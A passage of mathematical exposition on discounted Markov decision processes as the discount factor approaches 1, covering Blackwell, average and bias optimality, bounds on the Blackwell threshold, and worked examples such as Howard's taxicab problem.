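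Nothing that happens in a finite stretch of time affects the average. For the country's net income, two policies are average-optimal. Both invest heavily at High and Medium, but at Low one invests heavily and the other moderately. Either way, the country eventually reaches High and nets 8 billion a year from then on. Heavy investment gets it out of Low in 5/3 years on average, while moderate investment takes 5/2 years. Above γ = 5/8, only heavy investment is optimal at Low, so the policy that invests moderately there is average-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal.

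### The value of a policy near γ = 1

Each policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, and its size is at most M/(1−γ), where M is the largest absolute reward. Near γ = 1 it therefore has an expansion in powers of 1−γ:

V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + h(s) + (1−γ)·h₁(s) + (1−γ)²·h₂(s) + …

The first coefficient, g, is the average reward per step. The second, h, is the bias, which is the total reward an agent gains or loses by starting at s, compared with earning the average reward at every step. Substituting the series into V = R + γPV and matching powers of 1−γ gives g = Pg and g + h = R + Ph.

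With heavy investment, a country at High earns its average of 8 from the first year, so h is 0 there. At Medium, heavy investment nets 4 and reaches High with probability 3/5, so 8 + h = 4 + 2/5·h and h = −20/3. The same calculation at Low separates the two average-optimal policies:

| Investment at Low | g from every level | h at High | h at Medium | h at Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heavy | 8 | 0 | −6.7 | −20 |
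| moderate | 8 | 0 | −6.7 | −24.2 |

Climbing from Low costs the country 20 billion compared with netting 8 billion a year from the start. If it invests moderately at Low, the climb costs 24.2 billion.

At rates close enough to 1, the first coefficient in which two policies differ determines which is better, just as the first difference in expected reward does near γ = 0.

The result is a series of increasingly strict criteria. Average optimality compares only g, and bias optimality also compares h among the policies that tie on g. In 1969, Arthur Veinott extended the series to every later term. In Veinott's definition, a policy π is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π′ and every starting state, the limit of

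(V of π − V of π′) / (1−γ)ⁿ

as γ rises to 1 is at least 0 (it may be infinite). Average optimality is the case n = −1 and bias optimality the case n = 0. Many authors call these criteria sensitive optimality. The Blackwell-optimal policies are those that meet the criterion for every n, and Veinott proved that n = |S| is always enough. In deterministic environments with whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, an n of the order of √(|S|(1 + log W)) is enough, according to Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*.

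Even two bias-optimal policies can differ in discounted reward. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with two routes that each earn a total reward of 2 and then end in a state with reward 0. Suppose that one route gives a reward of 2 at once, while the other gives 1 at once and 1 a step later. Both have g = 0 and h = 2, but the first route's discounted reward is higher by 2 − (1 + γ) = 1 − γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. The criterion with n = 1 selects the first route.

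Bias optimality can also be defined without discounting, by averaging the running totals of the rewards over longer and longer periods. For the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and their average approaches 1/2, which is also the limit of the discounted value 1/(1+γ) as γ approaches 1. Veinott conjectured that under this criterion there is always an optimal policy that stays fixed over time, and Denardo and Miller proved it in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* (1968).

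Dewanto and Gallagher point out that when γ is extremely close to 1, a computer with limited precision may find only an average-optimal or bias-optimal policy. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, for example, the country's value is about 8 × 10⁹, and the choice of investment at Low changes it by only about 4, a difference that rounding errors can hide.

### Blackwell's theorem

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) treats the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones, a method Blackwell calls simpler than Howard's. Its main result is that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal at all discount rates sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) presents a proof based on the earlier fact that the values of two policies cross only finitely often.

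A policy that is optimal at every discount rate γ close enough to 1 is also average-optimal. At those rates its value is at least that of any other policy, and multiplying a policy's value by 1−γ and letting γ rise to 1 gives its average reward. Every finite problem has such a policy that stays fixed over time, and that policy is therefore average-optimal.

Turner and colleagues define Π*(R,1) as the limit of Π*(R,γ) as γ approaches 1, and this limit is the set of Blackwell-optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also write that optimal policies at γ = 1 ignore transient reward, meaning reward from states that the agent eventually leaves for good. This is true of average-optimal policies, which they define separately, but a Blackwell-optimal policy must still collect the most transient reward among policies with the same average reward.

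A rate at which some Blackwell-optimal policy has become optimal for good may still not be close enough to 1 to find one. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this with an agent that chooses once between three actions:

| Action | Value |
| --- | --- |
| a₁ | 1 |
| a₂ | 6γ − 8γ² |
| a₃ | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

Action a₂ is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and a₁ is optimal at all other rates. However, a₃ ties with a₁ at the touching point γ = 3/4, so a planner that solves the problem at exactly that rate may return a₃, although a₁ is the only Blackwell-optimal action. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the "Blackwell discount factor" as the rate above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which here is 3/4 rather than 1/2. They also describe a₃ as not average-optimal, but all three actions in their example end in a state with reward 0, so all three have an average reward of 0 and are average-optimal.

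### Long-run visit frequencies

State-visitation profiles also grow without limit, since their entries sum to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying a profile by 1−γ and letting γ rise to 1 gives the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in each state. These fractions sum to 1, and their dot product with the reward vector is the average reward. Turner and colleagues call them recurrent state distributions.

Different profiles can have the same long-run frequencies. From High, the country has 11 profiles at γ = 0.8 but only 7 sets of long-run frequencies. For example, a country that invests moderately at Medium eventually stays at Medium permanently, whether it invests lightly or moderately at High. These two policies have the same average reward for any reward on states, because the average does not depend on how quickly the country leaves High. Only three sets of frequencies can be uniquely best, and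 in each the country spends all its time at one level.

The frequencies can also jump when a policy changes slightly. Suppose an agent at x moves to y with probability p at each step and then stays there. If p is 0, it spends all its time at x, but if p is slightly above 0, it spends all its time at y in the long run. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that such jumps can make gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, inefficient for maximizing average reward.

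The flow equations need a change too. Adding them up over all states gives

total visits = 1 + γ · total visits,

which has no solution at γ = 1. Rewritten for frequencies, the equations require only that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, and the start probabilities disappear. But then the equations no longer record which states the agent can reach. If an agent can never leave x and never leave y, every division of time between x and y satisfies them, even if the start leads only to y.

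The linear programme for average reward therefore needs more constraints than the discounted one. Avrachenkov and colleagues give a dual form with two variables per state: minimise Σ μ(s)v(s), subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) and
v(s) + u(s) ≥ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) u(s′)

for every pair (s,a). At the solution, v is the best average reward from each state, and u has a role similar to the bias. Eitan Altman conjectured in 2006 that the relation between the two programmes follows from general properties of linear programmes whose constraints change with a small parameter, and Avrachenkov and colleagues prove it.

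### Some policies disappear in the limit

The set of policies that are uniquely optimal for some reward on states is the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. All of these policies stay in the set in the limit as γ falls to 0, but some can drop out in the limit as γ rises to 1.

Suppose that s₁ leads to x or m, that m leads only to y, and that s₃ leads to x or y. Once the agent reaches x or y, it stays there forever. Consider the policy that goes to x from s₁ and to y from s₃. With rewards of 1 at y, 0 at x and −c at m, going to y is better at s₃. At s₁, going to x is worth 0 from then on, while going through m costs c and then earns 1 at every later step. The agent prefers x when

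γ/(1−γ) < c, or γ < c/(1+c).

The policy is therefore uniquely optimal at γ = 0.9 if c is above 9, at γ = 0.99 if c is above 99, and at γ = 0.999 if c is above 999. No single value of c is large enough for every discount rate close to 1.

Other rewards do not help. For the policy to be uniquely optimal, R(y) must be greater than R(x), and

R(x) − R(m) > γ/(1−γ) · (R(y) − R(x)).

For a fixed reward function, the left side is constant, while the right side grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The inequality must therefore fail once γ is close enough to 1, because a sufficiently patient agent will accept any finite loss at m to earn more at every later step. If R(y) = R(x), the policy can still be Blackwell-optimal, but the two choices at s₃ then tie.

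The opposite policy, which goes to m from s₁ and to x from s₃, disappears in the same way. So at any given γ between 0 and 1, four policies in this environment are each uniquely optimal for some reward, but only two of them stay uniquely optimal at all rates close to 1 when the reward is held fixed.

The country loses two of its five optimal policies when the discount rate reaches 1. Under one of them, it invests heavily at High and Medium and lightly at Low, so it stays at High or Low once it gets there. But a patient country leaves whichever of those two levels has the smaller reward. If the rewards are equal, High and Low have the same value, so heavy and light investment tie at Medium. The policy of investing heavily at High and lightly at the other two levels disappears for the same reason.

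### Policies with one recurrent class survive

In the example with m, the agent settles at x or y depending on where it starts. A recurrent class is a set of states that a policy never leaves once it enters and keeps revisiting, so x and y are two separate classes. A uniquely optimal policy with only one recurrent class never disappears in the limit.

Let π be strictly greedy for V, and set

R(s) = V(s) − max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′),

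which is what the transfer formula gives when γ* = 1. Because π attains the maximum in every state, R = V − PV, where P is the transition matrix of π. The discounted value of π under this reward is

(I − γP)⁻¹(V − PV) = V − (1−γ)(I − γP)⁻¹PV.

The last term is a weighted average of V over the states that π visits after the start. As γ rises to 1, this term approaches the long-run average of V. With one recurrent class, the long-run average is the same number k from every starting state, so the value of π at s approaches V(s) − k. Subtracting a constant does not change which actions are greedy. Because π is strictly greedy for V, a small enough error in this approximation does not change them either. So at every γ close enough to 1, π is strictly greedy for its own value function and is therefore uniquely optimal.

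For the country, if V is 1 at Medium and 0 at High and Low, the strictly greedy policy is to invest lightly at High, moderately at Medium and heavily at Low. The formula gives rewards of −0.75 at High, 0 at Medium and −0.6 at Low. The policy takes the country to Medium as quickly as possible and keeps it there, and with these rewards it is uniquely optimal at every γ between 0 and 1.

If every policy in an environment has only one recurrent class, no uniquely optimal policy disappears. This condition is not necessary, because in the example with m, all four policies have the two recurrent classes x and y, yet two of them remain.

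For a single starting state, only the states that the policy reaches from there matter. In a deterministic environment, its route always ends in one cycle. We can use the formula for rewards along the route and give all other states rewards so low that leaving the route is never optimal. Some fixed reward on states therefore makes any given non-dominated profile from a single start uniquely optimal at all rates close to 1. This can fail in a stochastic environment. Suppose that a new state s₀ leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. The policy that goes to x from s₁ and to y from s₃ then has a non-dominated profile from s₀, but no fixed reward on states makes it uniquely optimal at all rates close to 1.

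### Reward on state–action pairs

If reward can depend on the action, any set of policies that can be the optimal set at some γ between 0 and 1 can also be the Blackwell-optimal set, because the earlier method of rewarding only the allowed actions works at every such γ.

Even with this kind of reward, average optimality distinguishes fewer policies than discounting does. Suppose the reward is 1 for going to x from s₁, for going to y from s₃ and for every action in the other states. An agent that goes to m from s₁ misses one reward and then receives 1 at every step, so its average is still 1. Going to x from s₁ gives the same average, although it is better at every γ below 1.

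### Averaging over the states a policy visits

A policy that is best from every state always exists if the agent can choose any policy. In large problems, however, a learning program often uses a compact formula that cannot express every policy. The best available policy may then depend on the starting state. Suppose that at γ = 0.5 the country's government must make the same investment at every level:

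| Policy | Value from High | From Medium | From Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always heavy | 16 | 11 | 4.13 |
| always moderate | 15.33 | 10 | 4.29 |

Neither policy is better from all three starting levels, so the government must weight the levels before it can choose. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) discuss how to weight states in a task that never ends. They reject using the start probabilities, because the agent may never return to its starting states. They consider it more natural to weight each state by d(s), the fraction of time that the policy itself spends there in the long run.

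With these weights, the discount rate drops out. The frequencies d stay the same after one more step, so averaging V = R + γPV over them gives

Σ d(s)V(s) = g + γ Σ d(s)V(s), and therefore Σ d(s)V(s) = g/(1−γ).

Dividing every policy's average reward by the same 1−γ doesn't change their order, so the policies are ranked by average reward at any γ. Naik and colleagues cite this result from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. They add that it also holds for any discounting scheme that treats all states alike, provided its weights on future steps have a finite, fixed sum.

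Their example has one state with a choice. Going left pays 1 immediately, while going right pays 2 after five steps. Suppose that both routes return to the choice after five steps and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. At the choice, left is better until γ reaches about 0.84. The average over each route's own states gives a different answer at γ = 0.5:

| Route | Value at the choice | Average value over the route's states | Average reward per step |
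| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An agent that always goes right spends a fifth of its time one step away from the reward of 2, where its value is about 2.06. The average includes this value, even though an impatient agent would not choose to go right to reach it. As Naik and colleagues stress, the usual discounted algorithms compare actions from the current state, so they do not in general maximise this average.

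Some researchers conclude that programs for endless tasks should maximise average reward directly. Raising γ towards 1 would also lead to an average-optimal policy if the program could represent every policy. But nobody knows in advance how close to 1 γ must be, and many learning algorithms become less stable as γ rises.

The case for discounting starts with the weights d, which change from policy to policy, so each policy's score comes from the states it visits. With fixed weights, such as the start probabilities, the discounted objective ranks all policies, and the ranking can still depend on γ. Naik and colleagues accept that such an objective may be useful in some applications, but regard it as an extension of the usual problem.

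Fixed start weights make most sense when the discount rate describes something real, such as a machine's daily risk of breaking down, which makes its early days count for more. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish these cases from ones where a programmer adds γ only to make the sums finite. They favour average reward when γ is added only for that purpose, but they also list advantages of discounting. Discounted methods work without knowing the recurrent classes, each step of the Bellman calculation shrinks errors, and a lower γ reduces the noise in some learning methods. A suitable γ close to 1 also separates good policies from bad ones in a task that ends, where every policy has an average reward of 0.

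Pitis derives discounting from axioms of rational choice, which gives a principled reason to discount. The resulting discount factor may depend on the state and action and may exceed 1 at times, as long as the agent discounts in the long run, so the axioms do not justify one fixed γ for every task.

### Infinitely many actions or states

Blackwell's theorem relies on a finite number of policies, and it can fail if an agent has infinitely many actions. A short derivation gives an example. Suppose that an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1, pays a²/2, and wins 1 on the next step with probability a. The value of this choice is

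γa − a²/2,

which is highest at a = γ. The optimal choice is different at every discount rate, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

If the only options are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, together with 1, the optimal choice is the one nearest to γ. It changes at γ = 1/4, 7/12, 17/24 and infinitely many later rates that approach 1. In both versions, the optimal choice approaches a = 1 as γ approaches 1. The choice a = 1 is not optimal at any γ below 1, but it is bias-optimal because it maximises a − a²/2.

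With infinitely many states, the limit can be much worse, even if the agent has only two actions in each state. Suppose that an agent in state k can stop and receive 1 − 1/k at every step from then on, or receive nothing now and move to state k + 1. Waiting one step and then stopping is better than stopping at once when

γ · (1 − 1/(k+1)) > 1 − 1/k, or γ > 1 − 1/k².

So at any k, an agent that is patient enough keeps waiting. As γ approaches 1, the optimal policies approach the policy of never stopping, which earns no reward.

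Further conditions can rule this out. Hordijk (1975), in *Regenerative Markov decision models*, allows countably many states, such as the possible lengths of a queue, and infinitely many actions if the action set is compact and rewards vary continuously with the action. The main condition is that every policy keeps returning to one particular state, with limits on how much can happen between returns. Any limit of discounted-optimal policies is then average-optimal, and also bias-optimal among policies that stay fixed over time. Hordijk shows that the condition covers a warehouse that takes back orders and a queue whose owner controls arrivals through the price. Under a similar condition, Hordijk and Sladky, in *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, derive the expansion in powers and show that Veinott's criteria have equivalent forms.

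### Agents that care about risk

All the criteria so far compare expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that maximises

(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θX)],

where X is its total discounted reward. A negative θ makes the agent avoid risk, a positive θ makes it seek risk, and as θ approaches 0 the formula approaches the expected value of X.

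Discounting makes such an agent change its behaviour over time. After one step, everything still to come counts only γ times as much, so the agent treats the remaining risk as if θ were γθ. After n steps, γⁿθ replaces θ. The best action in a given state may therefore depend on the step, and an optimal policy is a sequence of rules u₀, u₁, u₂, …. Even a finite problem has infinitely many such sequences, so the proof by counting crossings does not work.

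A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. For each n, there is a threshold below 1 such that repeating the rule uₙ forever is optimal for the long-run risk-sensitive average at every γ above the threshold. The threshold may depend on n. The theorem does not provide a single policy that is optimal for the discounted problem at all rates close to 1.

If γ stays fixed instead, γⁿθ shrinks towards 0, and the agent eventually settles on a rule that is optimal for expected reward. Pitera and Stettner point out that this rule may differ from the rules optimal for the risk-sensitive average. A risk-averse agent may therefore end up acting as if it were indifferent to risk when γ is fixed, whereas its first rule still reflects its risk aversion as γ approaches 1.

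## Computing the change points and bounding the last one

Solving a decision problem at one discount rate gives an optimal policy, but not the range of rates over which it stays optimal. In *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, Smallwood (1966) developed a procedure for finding the rate at which two policies tie, and extended it to map the optimal policies over any range of rates. Smallwood wanted this map because people often don't know the discount rate precisely. Hordijk and colleagues later found a way to follow the optimal policy from γ = 0 to the last change point below 1.

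### Following the optimal policy from γ = 0 upwards

The method is a version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programmes that starts at one corner of a polytope and moves to neighbouring corners until no neighbour is better. If every state has a positive start probability, each corner of the polytope of profiles is a deterministic policy, and each move (a pivot) changes the action in one state. To decide whether to move, the method calculates a reduced cost for every unused action. Up to a positive factor, this is the loss from taking the action once and then following the current policy. A policy is optimal exactly when none of its reduced costs is negative.

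Normally γ is a fixed number, and so are the reduced costs. Hordijk and colleagues instead leave the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ as a symbol and fill the simplex table with ratios of polynomials in ρ. All entries of a table share one denominator, which is positive at every ρ above 0. The sign of a reduced cost therefore depends only on its numerator, which has degree at most n + 1 in a problem with n states. The calculation then runs as follows:

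1. Start at γ = 0, where ρ is infinite, with the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state.
2. Lower ρ until the reduced cost of some action reaches 0 and is about to become negative.
3. Pivot, so that this action replaces the current one in its state.
4. Repeat with the new policy until no reduced cost becomes negative before ρ reaches 0.

The last policy is Blackwell-optimal, meaning optimal at every γ close enough to 1. If several actions tie for the highest immediate reward, the tie-breaking procedure of Feinberg and He gives a suitable starting policy.

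### The taxicab problem

In Howard's taxicab problem, cruising has the higher immediate reward in all three towns, but waiting at a stand makes it more likely that the driver is next in town 2, which has the best fares. In town 2, waiting lowers the immediate reward by 1 and raises this chance from 0 to 7/8. Waiting lowers the reward by 3 in town 3 and by 5.25 in town 1, and in both towns it raises the chance from 1/4 to 3/4. As γ rises, the driver starts to wait in town 2 first, then in town 3 and finally in town 1.

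The first change is the one at γ = 16/115 ≈ 0.139, or ρ = 6.1875. After the pivot, the driver waits in town 2 and cruises elsewhere. Solving for the new policy's values gives the loss from waiting once in town 3:

(192ρ² − 32ρ − 129) / (2(4ρ + 3)(8ρ + 3)).

To locate the root of the numerator, Hordijk and colleagues use Sturm's theorem, which counts the roots of a polynomial in an interval. The method builds a list that starts with the polynomial and its derivative. Each later entry is the remainder from dividing the entry two places back by the previous one, with its sign reversed, and the list ends when a division leaves no remainder. The number of distinct roots in the interval is the difference between the number of sign changes along the list at one end and at the other. For 192ρ² − 32ρ − 129, the list continues with 384ρ − 32 and the constant 391/3. The signs are −, +, + at ρ = 1/2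 and +, +, + at ρ = 1, so there is exactly one root between these rates. They are also +, +, + at the first change point, ρ = 6.1875, so there is no root between 1 and that point. Halving the interval from 1/2 to 1 ten times, keeping the half with the root each time, locates the root to within 0.0005, at ρ ≈ 0.907, or γ ≈ 0.524.

The root count from Sturm's theorem includes points where a reduced cost touches 0 without becoming negative. The current policy stays optimal beyond such a point, so the planner has to check the sign just past each root before pivoting.

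After the second pivot, the loss from waiting in town 1 has the numerator 1344ρ² + 1056ρ − 379, which reaches 0 at ρ ≈ 0.268, or γ ≈ 0.789. No reduced cost becomes negative after that. The long-run visit frequencies also give each policy's average reward:

| Discount rate γ | Interest rate ρ | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.139 | above 6.19 | cruise | cruise | cruise | 9.20 |
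| 0.139 to 0.524 | 6.19 to 0.907 | cruise | wait | cruise | 12.50 |
| 0.524 to 0.789 | 0.907 to 0.268 | cruise | wait | wait | 13.15 |
| above 0.789 | below 0.268 | wait | wait | wait | 13.34 |

Howard's original problem has a third option in towns 1 and 3, waiting for a radio call. Hordijk and colleagues leave it out, which does not affect the optimal policies because waiting for a call is not optimal at any γ. With the fares listed in the course notes *MDP Taxi*, a radio call is worth 4.25 on average in town 1 and 4.5 in town 3. Cruising pays at least 2.5 more in either town and leads to town 2 more often. The values of towns 1 and 3 never differ by enough to outweigh these advantages.

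### What the calculation costs

Hordijk and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations for both methods. Let A be the number of state–action pairs, k the number of intervals between change points, ε the required precision, and ρ̄ the interest rate above which the first policy is optimal. Apart from constant factors, the estimates are:

Smallwood: k·n²·(n + A·log₂(1/ε))
Hordijk and colleagues: A·n²·(n² + k·(n + log₂(ρ̄/ε)))

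For 40 states, 800 state–action pairs, 10 intervals and 20 halvings per root, the formulas give about 0.26 billion and 2.8 billion operations. Smallwood's method takes less computation because it compares the current policy only with those that differ from it in one action, and doesn't update a whole table. But it works within a fixed range of rates that ends below 1, so it cannot establish that the last policy it finds is Blackwell-optimal.

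The example is the size that Hordijk and colleagues give for Howard's car replacement problem. Their table for it would have 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. They thought a 1985 mainframe could presumably handle this, but recommended methods that exploit the problem's structure. Both estimates also depend on k, and the proven bounds on k can grow exponentially with the number of states.

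A planner who wants only a Blackwell-optimal policy can skip the search for roots. Near ρ = 0, the first nonzero coefficient of a polynomial determines its sign, so the planner can start from any policy and pivot whenever a reduced cost is negative near ρ = 0. Each pivot takes on the order of A·n³ operations and improves the policy at every sufficiently small ρ, so no policy can come up twice and the calculation must end. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) returns to computing with ratios of polynomials to find such policies. Another method, by Michael O'Sullivan and Arthur Veinott, solves 3(n + 1) linear programmes in sequence and runs in polynomial time. Grand-Clément and Petrik, who describe it, knew of no public implementation in 2023.

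### The last change point

A simpler way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve the ordinary discounted problem once, at a rate above the last change point. Above this point, called the Blackwell threshold, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. The threshold is about 0.789 for the taxi driver and 5/8 for the country's net income.

The rate above which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal can be lower than the threshold. In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example with three actions, the policy stays optimal above 1/2, and the threshold is 3/4. All Blackwell-optimal policies have the same value at rates near 1, and therefore at every rate, so the rate above which they stay optimal is the same for all of them. That rate is the last break point, and any change points above it must be touching points.

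Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often confused the two rates. In the example, an approximate planner could choose the wrong action when γ is near 3/4, as well as when it is exactly 3/4. At γ = 0.76, the wrong action loses only about 0.0002.

### Why the threshold cannot be too close to 1

To choose a safe rate in advance, a planner needs an upper limit on the threshold. No limit below 1 holds for all problems. If an agent can take W now or receive 1 at every step from the next one on, it prefers the steady income when γ is above W/(W+1), which approaches 1 as W grows. The limit must therefore depend on the numbers in the problem. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value and all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/m. Any problem with rational rewards and probabilities fits this description after its rewards are rescaled.

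Grand-Clément and Petrik start from the numerator of the difference between two policies' values, a polynomial in γ with roots at γ = 1 and wherever the values cross. Multiplying it by a power of m makes its coefficients integers. A theorem Siegfried Rump published in 1979 gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of such a polynomial, based on its degree and the size of its coefficients. Since γ = 1 is also a root, the last crossing must be at least this far below 1.

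The reason is easiest to see with the interest rate, because γ = 1 corresponds to ρ = 0. Take a polynomial

b₀ + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + …

whose coefficients are whole numbers no larger than H in size, and divide out any common power of ρ so that b₀ is not 0. Then b₀ is at least 1 in size. At a root between 0 and 1, the other terms must cancel it, so

1 ≤ H(ρ + ρ² + …) = Hρ/(1−ρ), and therefore ρ ≥ 1/(H + 1).

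This is a form of Cauchy's bound. For the polynomial behind the taxi driver's last change, H is 1344, so the root must be at least 1/1345 ≈ 0.0007. The actual root is 0.268. Most of the difference arises because the bound allows for a constant term of 1, while the actual constant term is −379.

Grand-Clément and Petrik extend the technique to robust problems, in which the planner prepares for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. If the set for each state and action has finitely many corners and the probabilities at those corners are multiples of 1/m, the same limit applies.

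### Comparing policies that differ in one state

Allamigeon and colleagues obtain much better limits by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because the threshold is a crossing of two such policies. A policy that is optimal at the threshold but not Blackwell-optimal uses only actions that are optimal at that rate. At least one of these actions must stop being optimal as γ rises to 1, or the policy would be Blackwell-optimal. Switching a Blackwell-optimal policy to that action in that one state gives a policy that ties with the original at the threshold and is worse just above it.

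The paper's proof assumes that some policy that is not Blackwell-optimal is also optimal at rates just below the threshold. This is false if the threshold is a touching point, but the theorem still holds because the argument above covers both cases.

The polynomials for these comparisons are smaller because the loss from one action involves the values of only one policy. The degree is at most n − 1, compared with 2n − 1 for two arbitrary policies. In the taxicab problem, they are the quadratics above. Allamigeon and colleagues then apply Cauchy's bound and find that, at the threshold,

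1/ρ ≤ 4W · mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where the last factor is a binomial coefficient that grows roughly like 2ⁿ. This holds for all finite problems with rewards and probabilities of the assumed form, random or deterministic.

For the taxi driver, n = 3 and m = 16. Multiplying the rewards by 4 and subtracting a constant gives whole numbers with W = 27. The formulas then compare as follows:

| | Distance of the threshold from 1 |
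| --- | --- |
| Limit of Grand-Clément and Petrik | at least 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Limit of Allamigeon and colleagues | at least 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Actual threshold | 0.21 |

Standard double-precision arithmetic has about 16 significant digits, so it cannot distinguish 1 from a γ that satisfies the first limit. The second limit is usable, though still far from the true value.

In the worst case, the threshold can be this close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a chain of n states. In the first state, the agent can stay, with reward 0, or try to advance, with reward −(2W − 1). Each of the n − 1 steps along the chain succeeds with probability 1/m, and a failure sends the agent back to the start. An agent that reaches the end receives a reward of 1 at every time step from then on. Because an attempt succeeds with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹, trying is worthwhile only when 1/ρ is at least (2W − 1)·mⁿ⁻¹. With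 five states, m = 10 and W = 1, the agent should not try until γ reaches about 0.9999.

The upper limit and this example share the factor mⁿ⁻¹, so the remaining gap is essentially the binomial coefficient. In an earlier example by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 1/ρ grows only like 2^(n/3). Allamigeon and colleagues also show that their limits on the degree and coefficients of the polynomials are essentially the best possible. Improving the upper limit would therefore require using another property of the polynomials or a method that doesn't involve them.

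### The gap in deterministic problems

When m = 1, the factor mⁿ⁻¹ disappears and the chain example becomes useless. Because every route in a deterministic problem ends in a cycle, the polynomials that compare two policies differing in one state have degree at most n in γ and coefficients no larger than 8W. Polynomials with such small coefficients can have only a limited number of repeated roots at 1, which leads to a stronger result. For a fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues show that 1/ρ at the threshold is at most of the order

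exp(c·√n·log n),

and that for infinitely many n there are problems where it exceeds

exp(c′·(n·log n)^(1/3)),

for some positive constants c and c′. For n = 1000, the expressions after the constants are about 218 and 19, so the gap is wide.

The paper's introduction gives the exponent √n·log n for earlier bounds without restricting it to deterministic problems. That exponent cannot hold for stochastic problems, because the exponent in the chain example is about n·log m.

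The hard deterministic problems come from polynomials with a root very close to 1. The rewards are the polynomial's coefficients and the alternative gives zero reward, as in the earlier construction of paths with chosen crossings, but here the agent collects the rewards in a cycle. The threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1, so closing the gap is closely tied to the number theory question of how close to 1 such a root can be.

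Simpler deterministic problems have much lower thresholds. If an agent must receive a reward of −1 at each of k steps before it receives 1 at every later step, doing so is worthwhile when 2γᵏ > 1. For k = 10 the threshold for γ is about 0.933, and 1/ρ at the threshold grows only in proportion to k.

### Two-player games

The same limits hold for games in which two players with opposite interests each control some of the states. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) had given weaker limits for these games. One of those limits relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition, and Allamigeon and colleagues correct it.

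A limit for one player extends to two because, when one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary decision problem with the same n, W and m. If a pair of policies is optimal at a rate above the limit, each policy is an optimal reply to the other. The rate is also above the threshold of each player's decision problem, so each policy remains an optimal reply at every higher rate. The pair is therefore Blackwell-optimal.

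This argument requires that only one player moves in each state. If both move at once, 1/ρ can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states, even when the aim is only to find average-optimal policies.

### Solving average-reward problems with γ near 1

Blackwell-optimal policies are also average-optimal, so a planner can solve any finite average-reward problem by solving the discounted problem with γ above the limit. Grand-Clément and Petrik were the first to show this without assumptions about how the states connect. Whether this is practical depends on the method used to solve the discounted problem. Linear programming takes polynomial time, because its running time grows with the number of digits needed to write γ, which is roughly proportional to n·log m + log W.

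The proven bounds for many other methods grow with 1/(1−γ) itself, and some bounds for learning programs that don't know the transition probabilities grow with its cube. In the taxicab problem, this cube is about 100 at the true threshold but about 5 × 10¹⁵ at the bound given by Allamigeon and colleagues. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for two-player games, and Gaubert and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind do not provide one.

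In deterministic problems, guaranteeing an average-optimal policy requires a much smaller 1/ρ than guaranteeing a Blackwell-optimal one. Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson showed in 1996 that γ above 1 − 1/(8Wn³) is enough for average optimality, and Allamigeon and colleagues reduce the required 1/ρ to 4W·C(n+1,3). With 100 states and W = 10, their bound is about 6.7 million, whereas their general bound for Blackwell optimality is about 8 × 10³⁰. No such reduction is possible for stochastic problems. In the chain example, an agent that never tries has an average reward of 0, while one that keeps trying eventually earns 1 at every step, so the discounted-optimal policy below the threshold is not even average-optimal.

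If a small loss in average reward is acceptable, a much lower γ can be enough. Suppose that the best average reward g is the same from every state, and let H be the difference between the largest and smallest bias of an average-optimal policy. The discounted value of that policy is at least g/(1−γ) − H from every state, so V* is too. Averaged over the states that a policy visits in the long run, its value equals its average reward divided by 1−γ. A discounted-optimal policy therefore has an average reward of at least

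g − (1−γ)·H.

For the taxi driver, H is about 13.8, so at γ = 0.99 the loss is at most 0.14 out of 13.34, and the actual loss is 0. To use this guarantee, a planner needs an estimate of H but doesn't need to know how close two policies' values can be.

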